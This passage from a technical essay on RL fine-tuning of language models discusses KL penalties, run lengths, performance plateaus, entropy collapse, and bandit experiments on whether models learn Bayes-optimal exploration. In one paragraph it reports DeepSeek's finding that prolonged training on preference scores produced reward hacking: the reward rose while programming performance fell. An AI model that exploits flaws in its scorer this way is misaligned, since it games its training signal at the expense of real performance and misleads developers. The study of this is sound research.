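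Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy, which removes the limit. With β = 0.1, each fully converged round multiplies the odds of exploring by 1.087. A model that initially explored in 10 per cent of its games would explore in more than half of them after 27 rounds, and further rounds would bring that share as close to 100 per cent as desired.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent projects leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained with neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own group tried a small penalty when training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group trained the final version without it.

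Without a penalty, the objective is return alone, so a Bayes-optimal policy is again optimal if the tasks require in-context adaptation. But stopping training early can leave the model almost as close to its starting point as a penalty would. In the one-logit example from the previous section, 500 updates with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1 raise the probability of exploring from 10 to about 15 per cent. Training to full convergence with β = 0.019 gives the same probability.

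The match is exact here only because the policy has a single adjustable number. In a real network, stopping early and adding a penalty can lead to different policies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as an implicit KL penalty and notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice if training stops at a chosen KL distance. But it expresses doubt that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues extends to early stopping.

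### RL's Razor

A model may also stay close to its starting point because it learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. For the language models, they made one pass through the training data.

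The researchers then tested the models on unrelated abilities. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with RL had kept their old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had caused substantial losses. The size of these losses depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. Among the language models, a simple curve based on this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in the losses.

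Training language models to full convergence took too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test in which a network labelled handwritten digits and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many different policies could therefore score perfectly, and the researchers could see which of them training produced. RL again moved the network less than supervised training did, and the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

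Supervised training can also protect old abilities, though. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with RL.

RL differs from supervised training in two ways that might explain the gap. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it lowers the probability of outputs that fail. Lai et al. (2025) attribute RL's advantage to its use of failed outputs. Shenfeld et al. tested this on the science questions with an RL method that learns only from successes, and the model stayed about as close to the original as it did with ordinary RL. A method that used failures, but with examples the model hadn't generated, moved it much further from the original. This suggests that training on the model's own outputs explains the gap, at least for that model and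 task.

To illustrate the proposed mechanism, suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, correct answer A with probability 0.3 and correct answer B with probability 0.1. If we discard the wrong answers and rescale, A has probability 0.75 and B has 0.25. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the optimal policy closest to the original.

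One of these conditions is that each update fits the model almost exactly to its successful outputs, which small gradient steps do not do. If each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient, A gains more than B at every step because the model gives A more often. By the time 99 per cent of answers are correct, A has a probability of about 95 per cent and B 4 per cent. The model still relies on answers it already gave, but does not end at the closest optimal policy. The researchers note that neural networks generally violate another condition of the theorem, which concerns the set of policies the network can represent.

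Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL on only one language model, with 3 billion parameters, and they say the relationship is unknown for the largest models. Staying close to the original model is also only part of what RL does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, compares training on a model's own outputs with training on a fixed set of preferences for summarising text. With the same loss function and number of updates, a small model's summaries beat human-written ones 56 per cent of the time after training on its own outputs and 50 per cent after training on the fixed set. The submission gives evidence that better control of the distance from the reference policy cannot fully explain such gains.

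The theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues describes a choice among equally good policies. Staying close to the reference policy does not make a worse policy optimal. In the two-pull game, exploring earns more, so unpenalised training would still favour it if training ran long enough with accurate enough estimates. But if the training tasks give the same reward whether or not the model gathers information first, training does not push the model to change how often it explores. A model that rarely explored before RL may then finish training with the highest possible reward and still rarely explore.

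## How long language-model RL runs are and what their plateaus show

The argument so far has assumed that RL fine-tuning is short and that it stops before its objective is fully optimised. Published figures support the second assumption better than the first. Some runs now cover millions of scored outputs, and several developers have sharply increased their spending on RL. But a score that levels off may reflect the limits of the training recipe, and the model may still be well short of the best policy.

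### Published run lengths

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one of the best-documented large runs. DeepSeek trained it with RL directly from a pretrained model, with no supervised stage. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training took 10,400 steps. Each step updated the weights once, using 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, so the whole run used about 5.3 million outputs. Training went through the questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. DeepSeek-R1, a more polished model from the same project, had two RL stages, and the second lasted 1,700 steps.

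Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps using ScaleRL, a recipe they developed. They describe ProRL, an earlier test of prolonged RL that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps. Academic runs can be much shorter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Gemma models for 200 steps and extended two of the runs to 350.

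| Run | Steps | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, second RL stage | 1,700 | About 0.9 million |
| ProRL | About 2,000 | At least 128,000 |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 7,400 | 15 million or 240 million |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 to 350 | 1.6 to 2.9 million |

The total number of outputs in the ScaleRL run is uncertain because Khatri and colleagues give the batch size as 2,048 prompts in one place, but elsewhere describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual 768 outputs. The total is about 240 million if 2,048 is the number of prompts, with 16 outputs each, or about 15 million if it is the number of outputs.

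Steps are a poor measure of a run's length because the number of outputs per step varies between runs. Cheng and colleagues used 8,192 outputs per step, so their 200 steps covered almost a third as many outputs as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) are not much better. R1-Zero and the long ScaleRL run each took about 100,000 GPU-hours, but ScaleRL used newer chips and trained a far smaller model.

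### RL's share of training compute

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75 per cent of the compute used for its pretraining, so it was fair to call that run "brief". They also cite company figures showing that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. If RL started at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute and grew tenfold while pretraining stayed the same, RL would use 27 per cent of the combined compute.

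*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, states that the company spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, after only a short supervised stage. DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, including the supervised data. The two companies may have counted different things, and almost 13 per cent of the larger model's cost went on grading its outputs, but the gap is still large. Xiaomi's training batches contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, while the 8,192 outputs that DeepSeek generated at a time for R1-Zero could have contained at most 0.54 billion.

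There appear to be no published figures for how many RL steps or episodes the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received, or for RL's share of their training compute. The tenfold increases are relative to starting amounts that the companies have not disclosed. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the strongest models receive only brief RL, but outsiders cannot say how long it lasts.

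More compute does not necessarily bring a model closer to convergence, because developers can use it for longer outputs or new kinds of task, which leaves less training for each task.

### Ceilings that move with the recipe

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DeepSeek's main RL stage for R1 as running "until convergence" on a variety of benchmarks. Convergence here means only that scores have stopped rising.

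R1-Zero's training shows how much such a plateau can depend on the set-up. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Part of the rise came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens and performance jumped. The model also changed how it worked through problems. Early in training it almost never wrote "wait" and rechecked its work, but it did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and much more often after step 8,000.

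Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to RL runs to predict where they level off. If C is the compute spent so far and R₀ the pass rate at the start, the pass rate is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

The pass rate is the share of correct outputs on problems the model did not train on. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, roughly the value for ScaleRL, the model has made 80 per cent of its gain at twice C_mid, 94 per cent at four times and 99 per cent at ten times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

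The ceiling is therefore predictable for a given recipe, but several changes to the recipe moved it:

- Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.
- Two newer loss functions gave a much higher ceiling than a widely used one.
- Larger batches, longer outputs and a larger model all raised it.
- Permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time also raised it.

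The return of a Bayes-optimal policy depends on the tasks, their probabilities, the rewards and the horizon, not on the computer's numerical precision. On the same problems, the same kind of model had a ceiling of 0.52 before a change in precision and 0.61 after it, so 0.52 cannot have been the optimum. There is no reason to think 0.61 is the optimum either, because a mathematics problem determines its own answer, and a policy with unlimited ability and time to think would have a pass rate of 1.

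Longer outputs and larger models change which policies are available. A model that can write 32,000 tokens can carry out calculations that do not fit into 14,000. A higher performance ceiling may therefore mean that the best available policy has improved, not that training has come closer to it.

Khatri and colleagues also found that once they combined their best choices, reversing any one of them usually changed the ceiling little and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. This suggests the combined recipe is robust, but another recipe could still do better.

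A fitted ceiling is also too imprecise to reveal small differences in behaviour. Khatri and colleagues put the error in A at about 0.02. In the two-pull game, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 0.554 per pull and the agent that never explores earns 0.550. The difference, 0.004, is one-fifth of that error.

Some runs show no plateau. Cheng and colleagues compared the saturating curve with a log-linear one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves often fitted almost equally well. When they extended training to 350 steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. They note that most runs with limited compute end long before a plateau would appear. They also cite Meta's report that its model Muse Spark made log-linear gains in training scores as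 RL continued. A pass rate cannot rise above 1, so this pattern has to end, but a run that still follows it has not converged.

### Entropy collapse

A plateau can also form because the model has stopped producing varied outputs. RL makes rewarded outputs more common, so entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, usually falls during training. If it falls so far that the outputs are nearly all alike, which researchers call entropy collapse, the algorithm has little to compare.

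A Bayes-optimal agent with one best action always takes it, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. But RL needs varied outputs during training to discover better policies, so entropy collapse does harm if it happens before RL has found them.

The common algorithm GRPO compares several outputs for the same problem and credits each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every output fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, which is an extreme case of the vanishing gradients described earlier. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 outputs contains no success 85 per cent of the time. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, this rises to 98 per cent. So if the model's outputs become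 less varied and a rare solution becomes rarer, the model can lose most of its remaining chances to learn that solution.

Likewise, a model that tries the unknown arm first in 1 per cent of two-arm games never does so in 85 per cent of groups of 16 games, so those groups contain no evidence about whether exploring first increases reward.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models solve fewer problems over many attempts after RL because their outputs have lower entropy. When they made a trained model's outputs random enough to match the base model's entropy, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. A model trained with a weak KL penalty did about as well on single attempts as one trained without it, but much worse when both had 128 attempts.

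Developers have several ways to keep outputs varied. ProRL combined a KL penalty with repeated resets and direct control of entropy. Many projects use a version of the algorithm that sets different limits on how far an update can raise and lower a token's probability. In tests by Tuyls and colleagues, the exploration bonus described earlier eliminated the loss of variety relative to the base model. These methods keep more alternatives available, but the algorithm still has to identify which one gets the most reward.

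### New behaviour or sharpening

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models new behaviour or only makes them more likely to do what they could already do, which is known as sharpening. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k outputs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds within k attempts is

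1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RL for mathematics, code and visual reasoning did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. During one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the RL model solved.

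A model given many attempts is more likely to guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly. They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

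Their results also suggest that training stopped far from the optimum. They compared six RL algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A policy that always gave the correct answers the base model finds occasionally would close this gap. The network may be unable to represent such a policy, because it would have to answer correctly without being told which of its attempts had succeeded.

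The main reply is that these runs were too short or used the wrong tasks. Khatri and colleagues report that ProRL's longer training produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that the comparison can change if evaluators check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On a set of programming problems, the direction of the change depended on whether the training data included code.

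The researchers also had a language model sort the models' solutions by strategy, using 16 solutions per problem. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 afterwards, which supports the sharpening view. However, 12.7 per cent of the RL model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 solutions to the same problem. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 5 per cent of the time will be missing from a set of 16 solutions 44 per cent of the time.

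A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that RL taught the model a new strategy either. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that pass@k can rise or fall when RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. For example, if RL raises an existing strategy's success rate from 0.05 to 1 per cent, pass@1024 rises from 40 to almost 100 per cent.

Cai and colleagues compared ordinary RL with a method that adds help from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find those at or just beyond the limit of its ability. They then trained it on worked solutions to a few of these problems, followed by RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The worked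 solutions came from outside the model, so the gain does not show that RL alone can find new strategies.

On the evidence as of late 2026, RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, depending on the base model, the training data and the test.

The dispute bears only indirectly on Bayes-optimality, because RL usually rewards single attempts. A policy that gives the same good answer every time can therefore be optimal even if its pass@256 is lower than the base model's. A fall in pass@k is a bad sign when the model has lost its only way of solving some problems, since later training then has no successes to reinforce.

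### Task mixes that keep changing

The result about Bayes-optimal agents assumes a fixed task distribution. RL for language models often changes the distribution during training, and sometimes the reward as well.

Filtering by difficulty is one cause, because it lets the policy affect which tasks it will face next. Khatri and colleagues drop problems that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time, which makes the remaining mix harder. Cai and colleagues remeasure difficulty at the start of every round and choose new training problems to suit the updated model.

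A variant of the two-pull game shows how this can change the optimal policy. Suppose the known arm still pays with probability 0.55, but the unknown arm pays with probability 0.8 on half of the machines and 0.2 on the other half. Exploring earns 1.115 on average, compared with 1.100 for pulling the known arm twice. Exploring earns 1.55 on the 0.8 machines and only 0.68 on the 0.2 machines, so a filter that removes easy tasks would remove the 0.8 machines first. Once half of the 0.8 machines are gone, exploring earns only 0.97 on average, and the best policy is never to explore.

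Changing the mix of training tasks matters most when the agent can't tell from the prompt which task it has been given. If a user's request is ambiguous, the best response depends on how often each possible meaning occurs in training. But a written mathematics problem has the same correct answer however often it appears in training, so filtering doesn't change the best response to it, as long as the network can represent all the answers.

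Developers also have a reason to keep adding environments, the simulated settings in which a model acts, such as a code project with tests. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways to spend a training budget and ranks new environments first unless each one costs more than about $40, which is 3.4 times the highest cost in the study. Xiaomi combined tasks from many environments in a single run, with various harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

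The reward can also change between training stages. For the second RL stage of R1, DeepSeek combined rewards for correct reasoning with scores from models trained on human preferences. Guo and colleagues report that this stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised its AIME accuracy only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, the finished R1 scored 78.8 per cent, while R1-Zero, which had trained only on reasoning tasks, scored 88.1.

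DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the scorer. In one example, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The developers stopped before convergence because they did not want the policy that maximised the reward.

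A model trained in stages may have no single Bayes-optimal target. Each stage starts from the model that earlier stages produced and pushes it towards the best policy for that stage's tasks and rewards. A researcher could calculate the best policy for the average of the tasks over the whole run, but no stage would have trained the model towards that policy.

### Comparison with the bandit experiments

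Mikulik and colleagues trained their small bandit networks for 100 million steps. If these are steps of play, with 20 per episode, the networks trained on 5 million episodes, about as many as R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs. If each step is a weight update, they trained on at least 100 million episodes. The longest published language-model runs are therefore not obviously short by number of episodes.

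The comparison is inexact because the networks had different amounts to learn from each episode. A bandit network started with random weights but had to learn only one family of two-action games. R1-Zero started with extensive knowledge and skills, so it needed far fewer examples to improve. But its outputs were often thousands of tokens long, and each received little feedback. A right-or-wrong grade provides at most one bit, so 5.3 million grades provide less than 0.7 megabytes.

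Starting from a pretrained model can also make exploring harder to learn. A model that initially explores in 1 per cent of two-pull games needs 790,000 games before the advantage of exploring equals one standard error. That is about 15 per cent of the number of outputs R1-Zero produced in training. A model that starts at 0.1 per cent needs 7.9 million games, which is more than R1-Zero's entire run.

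## Experiments on language models trained to explore and adapt

RL can teach a language model to explore only if exploring raises the reward during training. That requires tasks in which the prompt leaves out something useful, the model can discover it by acting, and the later benefit counts towards the reward for the earlier action. Several groups have trained models on such tasks. Their models adapt better than before, but none of the experiments shows a model close to Bayes-optimal.

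### When the objective rewards adaptation

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reasoning model can satisfy the usual RL objective by memorising answers. They prove that an optimal policy never needs to reflect, meaning to return to an earlier point in the reasoning after an unsuccessful step and try something else. Making a mistake and correcting it never earns more reward than going straight to the answer, and it earns less if extra steps are penalised.

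The researchers contrast this with the Bayes-adaptive objective, using a tree with four end points. One holds a reward of 1, and the agent knows only that all four are equally likely to be the one. A policy that cannot adapt to what it finds reaches the reward a quarter of the time, but a policy that remembers which end points were empty can keep searching until it succeeds, so its expected return is 1. With 512 end points, the fixed policy's expected return falls to 1/512, and they conclude that adapting can be exponentially better.

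The size of this advantage depends on letting the agent search for as long as it needs without penalty. With 512 end points, the adaptive agent has to check about 257 on average. If it had time to check only ten, its return would be 10/512, or about 2 per cent, though that is still ten times the fixed policy's return.

The comparison also assumes that the standard policy has no access to its earlier failures. A language model does, because its state is the whole text so far, including its unsuccessful attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a full history would also contain the rewards. But a model working on a new problem usually receives no rewards while it reasons, and their own method relies on the trained network to estimate its progress from the text. The two objectives are therefore closer for language models than the theorem suggests. If ordinary RL uses many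 tasks whose prompts leave the right action uncertain, its best policy already adapts, for the reason given earlier for meta-training.

The theorem matters most when a model can memorise its training problems. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for several passes through the data and limited its responses to 32 tokens. It learned to skip the reasoning and write only the answer. Its training accuracy matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. Memorising is harder in a run like R1-Zero's, which went through its questions only 1.6 times.

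### Training with several candidate answers

Zhang and colleagues' own method, BARL, tries to make reflection pay during training. For each problem, the model writes five solutions, and each final answer becomes a hypothesis alongside the correct one. At each point in the reasoning, a hypothesis has a weight proportional to

(model's current probability for that answer) × exp(−β × mismatch).

The mismatch is the total difference between the rewards the hypothesis predicts and those the model has received. Each reward measures how much a step of reasoning raised the model's probability for the correct answer. Suppose β is 1, and the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.3. If the mismatch is 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B, their weights are 0.22 and 0.27, so B now counts for more. BARL scores the next step by its weighted average value under all the hypotheses, which encourages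 the model to abandon an answer that the evidence counts against.

The researchers first tried BARL on a toy task in which a small transformer had to produce one symbol three times in a row. The rewarded symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Standard RL memorised the two training solutions and failed the test, while BARL succeeded. However, BARL received a list of hypotheses that included three 2s. A Bayes-optimal agent for the training tasks would give three 2s zero probability and have no reason to try them. BARL's success therefore came partly from the broader prior the researchers supplied.

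They also trained three language models on mathematics and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The middle column is for RL with an added reward for progress during reasoning.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

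BARL beat the progress reward by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, but in tests on the smallest model it needed up to 50 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO to reach a given accuracy. It did not save tokens by reflecting more often. The base model used more reflective phrases than the BARL model and was much less accurate, so counting phrases such as "let's reconsider" is a poor way to measure exploration.

### Training on bandit games

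Bandits are a cleaner test because every game can use new arms, so there are no answers to memorise. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games with five arms. Each training step used 64 new games of 50 pulls, and a run lasted 500 steps, or 32,000 games. In the main version, the arms' average rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward varied around its arm's average with the same variance.

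The researchers used several training signals. One was the ordinary reward from each pull. Another replaced that reward with a score based on the chosen arm's true average, which removes much of the randomness. A third gave the model 1 point whenever it chose the same arm as the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm and 0 otherwise.

UCB is a standard rule for bandits. It gives each arm the score

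average payment so far + C × square root of (log t / N),

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Here t is the total number of pulls, N is the number of pulls of that arm, and C sets the strength of the bonus for uncertainty. Chen and colleagues used C = 0.5. After 20 pulls, an arm that has averaged 1.0 over ten pulls scores 1.27, while one that has averaged 0.7 over two pulls scores 1.31. UCB therefore pulls the less familiar arm, although its average is lower. The rule uses no prior and is not Bayes-optimal.

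The researchers tested each agent on 64 games of 300 pulls. The last column of the table counts the games in which the agent never chose the best arm again after pull 50.

| Agent | Mean reward, first 50 pulls | Mean reward, 300 pulls | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 of 64 |
| RL on ordinary payments | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 of 64 (1.6%) |
| RL on true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 2 of 64 (3.1%) |
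| RL on matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 5 of 64 (7.8%) |
| Supervised training on UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4 of 64 (6.2%) |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 2 of 64 (3.1%) |
| Always the best arm so far (greedy) | 0.91 | 1.01 | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0 of 64 |

An agent that knew the best arm from the start would average about 1.16. RL on ordinary rewards closed much of the gap, but over 50 pulls the trained model still scored only 0.81, against 0.91 for a greedy rule on the same set of bandits. None of the baselines was Bayes-optimal, but the best policy for 50 pulls must score at least as high on average as UCB or greedy play, because it could copy either of them. The trained model's lower score is therefore evidence that training stopped short of the optimum. Training discounted later rewards, so it did not aim for exactly this total, but discounting puts more weight on early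 pulls, where greedy play already does well.

The prompt also made the task easier by listing the number of pulls and average payment for each arm, the same kind of summary that helped GPT-4 in the earlier tests.

RL on ordinary rewards raised the smaller model's score over the first 50 pulls only from 0.39 to 0.41, while supervised training on UCB raised it to 0.92. The network could therefore represent a much better policy than the one RL found. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of crediting an exploratory pull for rewards that arrive many pulls later.

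### When a Bayes-optimal agent abandons the best arm

Chen and colleagues treat the abandoned arms as a warning that training produces greedy agents, which do well on average but sometimes give up on the best arm too early. But the counts are small, and one game in 64 is no evidence of a change. The five games after training on UCB are more suggestive, because if five such games were split at random between two agents with 64 games each, all five would go to the UCB-trained agent about 3 per cent of the time.

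A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle on the wrong arm, which researchers call incomplete learning. The game with a known arm at 0.55 shows roughly how often this can happen. Suppose the game never ends and each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the same discount that Chen and colleagues used for RL on ordinary payments. If the unknown arm has failed twice, the calculation is as follows.

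- Its expected payment is now 1/4, so another pull costs 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30.
- Suppose that this one pull would reveal the arm's true probability, which is more than it could really reveal. The agent would then keep the arm only if it was better than 0.55, and this option is worth 0.0103 per later pull on average.
- With the discount, all later pulls together count 19 times as much as the current one, so the benefit is at most 19 × 0.0103 = 0.195.

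The expected loss from trying the unknown arm again is greater than the largest possible benefit, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the known arm. Pulling the known arm reveals nothing about the unknown one, so the agent's belief stays the same and it never goes back. When the unknown arm is the better one, its first two pulls both fail in 6.75 per cent of games, so the Bayes-optimal agent abandons the better arm in at least that share of them.

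This figure does not apply to five arms with normally distributed payments, so we can't use it to work out how often Chen and colleagues' agents should have given up. But the table also suggests that never giving up on an arm can lower an agent's score, since the untrained model and Thompson sampling never gave up on the best arm and had the two lowest scores over 50 pulls.

The discount also made long-term exploration less valuable in training than in the test. A reward 50 pulls ahead had 8 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, while the test weighted all 300 pulls equally. An agent could follow its training objective perfectly and still explore too little for the 300-pull test.

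### A learned substitute for UCB

The agent rewarded for matching UCB had a different optimal policy, which was to copy UCB exactly, whether or not UCB was the best way to play. It chose the same arm as UCB more than 80 per cent of the time during the first 50 pulls, so its training also stopped short of the optimum.

The agent's written reasoning suggests that it learned a different formula instead. In 98 per cent of its answers, it used a bonus of C × square root of (log(N + 1) / N), which depends only on N, the number of times it has pulled that arm. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing as the game goes on, so UCB always returns to the arm eventually, but under the learned formula the arm's score stays fixed and the agent may never try it again.

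Chen and colleagues regard it as a flaw that an arm's learned bonus stays fixed while the agent leaves that arm alone. But an arm's Gittins index also stays fixed then, and *The Gittins Index* (2025) confirms that choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal when the arms are independent. Staying fixed is therefore not an error in itself, though the learned bonus may still be the wrong size.

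UCB can also take far longer to return to an arm it has stopped pulling than any real game would last. In one of the researchers' examples, an arm had averaged −1.421 over two pulls, while the favourite had averaged 1.110. With C = 0.5, UCB would not try the poor arm again for more than 10²² pulls.

The agent did not follow its own formula reliably either. In the same example, it calculated the bonus for an arm with two pulls as 0.549 instead of 0.741, because it left out the square root. When its choice did not match the formula, it took the greedy option more than 86 per cent of the time.

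### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied similar games using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Before RL, the models tended to settle on the best of the few arms they had tried. In games with ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average and the larger two tried 65 per cent. With 20 arms, the largest models tried only 45 per cent.

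Leaving some arms untried can be right when there is little time to use the information. In the games with 20 arms, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which begins by trying every arm. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game, but a Bayes-optimal agent would also account for the game's length.

The smallest model also had a cruder bias towards repeating whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had produced low rewards. In a test with histories designed to reveal this bias, it chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it still strongly favoured the best action it had tried.

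To separate knowledge from action, the researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score, and then act on the result. They counted a calculation as correct if it identified the arm that UCB would choose. They reported that 87 per cent of calculations were correct, although their detailed breakdown adds up to 90. In 58 per cent of all decisions, the model calculated correctly and then picked the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. It calculated correctly and chose the UCB arm in only about 21 per cent.

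This gap shows that a correct calculation in a model's reasoning need not control its next action. That holds whether or not UCB is the best policy, because the model had instructions to follow it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) presents similar evidence from models' internal activity in a navigation task. A simple value model fitted to that activity recovered the shortest-path actions better than the actions the agent took. But an observer may be able to extract information that the network does not use, as the experiments on small networks showed.

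Schmied and colleagues then applied RL with a KL penalty to the two smaller models for 30,000 updates. Regret fell in both. The smallest model ended up trying 12 per cent more of the arms than before, although after 10,000 updates it was trying fewer than at the start. The earlier two-pull calculation produced the same pattern, because an agent that cannot yet use what it discovers first learns to explore less. The experiment does not establish that this caused the early drop here.

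An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and brought regret closer to UCB's. RL on the ordinary rewards alone had therefore not converged to the best policy, because moving from the best policy to a different one could not have lowered average regret. Making the model try every arm at the start also improved its results considerably.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models became greedier with training. The models behaved differently before training, which explains at least part of the difference. Chen's 7-billion-parameter model initially chose the arm with the best average in only 49 per cent of its first 50 pulls, so it had a lot to gain from exploring less. After RL on ordinary rewards, it chose that arm 78 per cent of the time. Chen's smaller model began at 86 per cent and fell slightly, to 81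 per cent, after the same kind of training. RL can therefore increase or reduce exploration, depending on how the pretrained model behaves.

### Rewards that span several attempts

Unlike bandit games, which give a reward after every pull, many practical tasks give one only at the end of an attempt, and an agent learns most by trying again. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a training method for such tasks. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its context for the next attempt.

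Ordinary RL credits an action only with the result of the current attempt. LaMer's important change is to credit it with the results of later attempts too, multiplied by 0.6 for each further attempt. A failed attempt can therefore be rewarded for revealing something that helps later. If a success is worth 1, a failed first attempt is credited with 0.6 if the second succeeds, or 0.36 if success comes only on the third.

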